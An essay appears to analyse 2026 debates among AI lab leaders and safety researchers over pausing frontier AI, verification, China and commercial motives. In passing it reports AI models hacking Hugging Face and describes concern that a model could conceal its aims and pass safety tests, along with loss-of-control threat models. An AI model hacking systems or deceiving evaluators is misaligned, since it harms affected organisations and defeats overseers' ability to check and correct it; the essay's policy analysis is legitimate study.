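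Hassabis went further in a separate interview. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing, he said, "I think so," as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Amodei regretted the lack of an enforceable agreement but did not promise to join one. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* quotes Amodei as saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world", but the Forum's transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes the line to Hassabis.

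A month later Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause. In 2023 it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 24 February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* made any delay depend on competitors. In an appendix, the company promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to do so if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

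Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable foreign spies was not yet possible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

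In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, though they did not call for an immediate pause. They promised that Anthropic's research institute would help build systems to verify that developers elsewhere had stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The participants would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes.

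*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, asked for less. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down at that point, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. By that evening 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and 533 of them worked at Anthropic.

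### Would better inspections win over the lead-first camp?

The camps agree on much of the preparation. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then using it for a coordinated halt. Anthropic's June proposal and the July statement would also help to build such a switch, but MIRI is much more certain that governments will have to use it.

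Anthropic has doubts about whether an agreement could be verified. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that any country or company that secretly continued training could take the lead. Kokotajlo is more confident about verification, partly because large data centres are hard to hide, though finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing.

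In August, AI Frontiers proposed whole-lab inspection, which relies on existing methods, providing a direct test of the verification explanation. Amodei still rejected a pause in November, then conditionally supported one in December. This shift fits that explanation, but nothing suggests that an inspection plan caused it. He also doubts that China would join, and better inspections would not help if it refused.

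The agreement-first camp is not especially confident about verification either. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify restrictions on research. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, though they write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that it would need strict monitoring and might need military force. The two camps see many of the same gaps in verification but differ in how much assurance they would require before signing an agreement.

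### Is it about what China wants?

Amodei's pessimism about China joining an agreement fits this explanation better, but expecting China to refuse is different from expecting it to sign and cheat. His position in December also implies that he would accept China's participation if others could verify it. Dodge and Hochberg, who do expect Beijing to cheat, fit the explanation more closely, but they are outside the lead-first camp because they have no plan to use a lead for safety.

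Those who want an agreement first do not view Beijing much more favorably than those who want a democratic lead first. Kokotajlo assumes that China spies extensively. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for a treaty on self-preservation rather than goodwill. They argue that a government that understood superintelligence would be desperate to sign a treaty and help enforce it, because its leaders would expect to die if anyone built it.

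They suspect that people who expect cheating imagine an AI project with a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some government might be reckless enough to take that gamble, but they think the real odds are far worse. On this view, predicting China's behaviour depends partly on predicting how dangerous AI will look to its leaders.

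The weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that Chinese leaders will act on the danger they perceive, which may be much lower than the real one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that leaders may not believe them, but answer that an alliance of great powers, including China, could deter a government that didn't understand the danger. That works against a small country, but if China itself were unconvinced, the alliance would lack one of its two most important members and would have to deter a nuclear power.

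### Do the camps disagree about time?

Amodei and Kokotajlo have similar forecasts. Amodei wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if progress continued at its usual rate for only another year or two, which is not much sooner than Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated. The milestones differ, but the gap in timing is much too small to explain why Kokotajlo would let China catch up with the frontier while Amodei wants to extend the American lead. Hassabis expected the longest wait of the three, yet in January he was more willing than Amodei to back a joint pause.

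The camps moved closer in 2026 as AI progress sped up. Amodei began to call for slower development, and Kokotajlo came to favour American regulation before a deal with China. But OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face in July, which was evidence about control of AI as well as its speed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios.

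The larger disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher objected that a plan to race ahead of China would provide only a couple of months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months was nowhere near enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that 80 years "might well be enough".

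Estimates of how long it will take to make AI safe differ by decades, while forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by a few years. The safety estimates are mostly judgments about how hard AI will be to control.

### How likely is a well-meaning leader to lose control?

The two camps may disagree mainly about whether a well-intentioned democracy that won the race and spent its lead on safety would still lose control of its AI. If so, people's estimates of that risk should roughly predict which policies they favour, and new evidence of AI systems misbehaving should push supporters of a democratic lead towards limits on AI.

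Estimates of the danger match the preferred strategies fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares put the danger highest and want a ban. MIRI proposes a halt, and Kokotajlo, who is somewhat less pessimistic, proposes a slower pace. Amodei, who told the Davos audience that he was sceptical of people who saw doom as the most likely outcome, wants democracies to establish a lead first.

Hassabis is harder to place because he called the technical problem "very tractable" but was open to a pause. He meant that it was tractable if researchers had enough time and the best minds worked on it together, and he thought it would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other. A pause would help provide that time and collaboration.

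Amodei's shift during 2026 also fits the view that his estimate of the danger drives his policy. In June he expected serious risks from autonomous AI before long but thought rules like those for aircraft were enough for the time being. By September, after the Hugging Face attack and a summer of faster progress, he wanted the whole frontier to slow down, though he had not become noticeably more hopeful about China. This evidence rests only on timing, and public pressure may have influenced him too.

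Some of the disagreement about control is over whether AI can help solve the problem. Anthropic reported an experiment from April in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

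That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate safety research during a lead of a year or two. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Kokotajlo worries that an AI might conceal its aims, and nobody can write such a score for that because a deceptive model would pass the test. Anthropic itself is unsure. Favaro and Clark thought future models might find solutions people have missed, or that small faults might compound as each model built the next, until people lost control.

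No published survey seems to ask AI safety researchers to choose between a binding agreement and a lead. The nearest large survey covered AI researchers in general. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey predates the events of 2026, but it shows that experts' estimates varied enough to support very different policies.

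### How bad would Chinese leadership be by comparison?

Two people could agree on the chance of losing control of AI and still disagree about China, if one considered a world led by the Chinese Communist Party nearly as bad as extinction. Amodei gives this danger great weight. In his June essay he warned of potentially permanent repression and concluded that this made it more important for the world's most powerful nations to be democracies. In late July, days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with his signature, he again warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, as Willison (2026) noted.

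Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to make the comparison, because if superintelligence kills whoever builds it, Beijing cannot use it to rule anyone. Kokotajlo does need to, and he ranks concentration of power as the second-worst of five dangers, behind loss of control and ahead of world war. But he worries about a few chief executives or a single president, in any country, commanding armies of AI systems. Amodei has a similar fear, but the two disagree about whose power is the most urgent threat. Kokotajlo would let other companies and countries catch up, whereas Amodei would keep the most dangerous governments behind.

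A rough calculation shows how the two judgments combine. Suppose a democratic lead would certainly prevent a Chinese victory but leave some chance of losing control of AI. Suppose also that an agreement would prevent both disasters unless China broke it and won. The table gives the highest chance of a Chinese victory at which the agreement would still be better.

| Chance that the democratic leader loses control | If Chinese victory is as bad as losing control | If it is half as bad | If it is one fifth as bad |
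|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | Any |
| 60% | 60% | Any | Any |

Neither policy would be that reliable, since a lead might not stop China and people might lose control of AI even under an agreement. Still, the table helps explain why the camps argue about different things. Someone in the top left cell needs an agreement that is at least 90% reliable, so inspections and Chinese intentions matter a great deal. Someone in the bottom row would accept a much less reliable agreement. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement and MIRI's willingness to go ahead with imperfect monitoring are both reasonable given how dangerous each thinks AI is.

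Disagreement about control therefore seems to explain most of the difference between MIRI's and Anthropic's positions. Between Kokotajlo and Amodei, disagreement about the danger of a Chinese lead probably matters more. How much more is hard to tell, because none of the statements compared specifies how much extra risk of extinction either man would accept to prevent a Chinese lead.

### Does commercial interest explain the lead-first view?

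Many critics doubt the AI companies' stated motives. Fudan University pointed to the stock market filing, and Quartz noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause option came shortly after it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. When the July statement appeared, critics complained of regulatory capture, in which established companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) also disputes the danger, rejecting the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI.

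The objection is especially strong on China policy. Export controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation protects its products. A promise to pause only if China does doesn't restrict the company as long as China refuses. These policies would benefit Anthropic even if its fears were mistaken.

O'Callahan (2026), a Google software engineer who signed the statement, responds in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the warnings were meant seriously. This is one person's impression of his acquaintances. Personal sacrifice is better evidence, and there is a little of it. Jacob Coxon signed while working at Anthropic, then left in September, complaining about the race between the laboratories.

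Commercial interest doesn't explain very well why people join one camp or the other. McGuire wants a wider lead first, despite coming to the subject through government and not an AI company. In January, Hassabis was more willing than Amodei to back a joint pause, although they had much the same commercial interests. Those interests could still make some estimates of the danger more comfortable to believe than others.

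Competition among American companies may do more than competition with China to explain how those companies would use a lead. Under the February policy, Anthropic promised to delay a highly capable model on its own only if no competitor, including OpenAI and Google, was close behind. A two-year lead over China would not trigger that promise if OpenAI were a month behind. A month before the policy, Amodei had said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work out their competition if China were not a threat.

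Congress could test that confidence without waiting for Beijing by requiring all the leading American companies to pause development together for three months. Chinese models are roughly four to nine months behind, so a company that opposed such a short pause could not easily cite Chinese competition as its reason.
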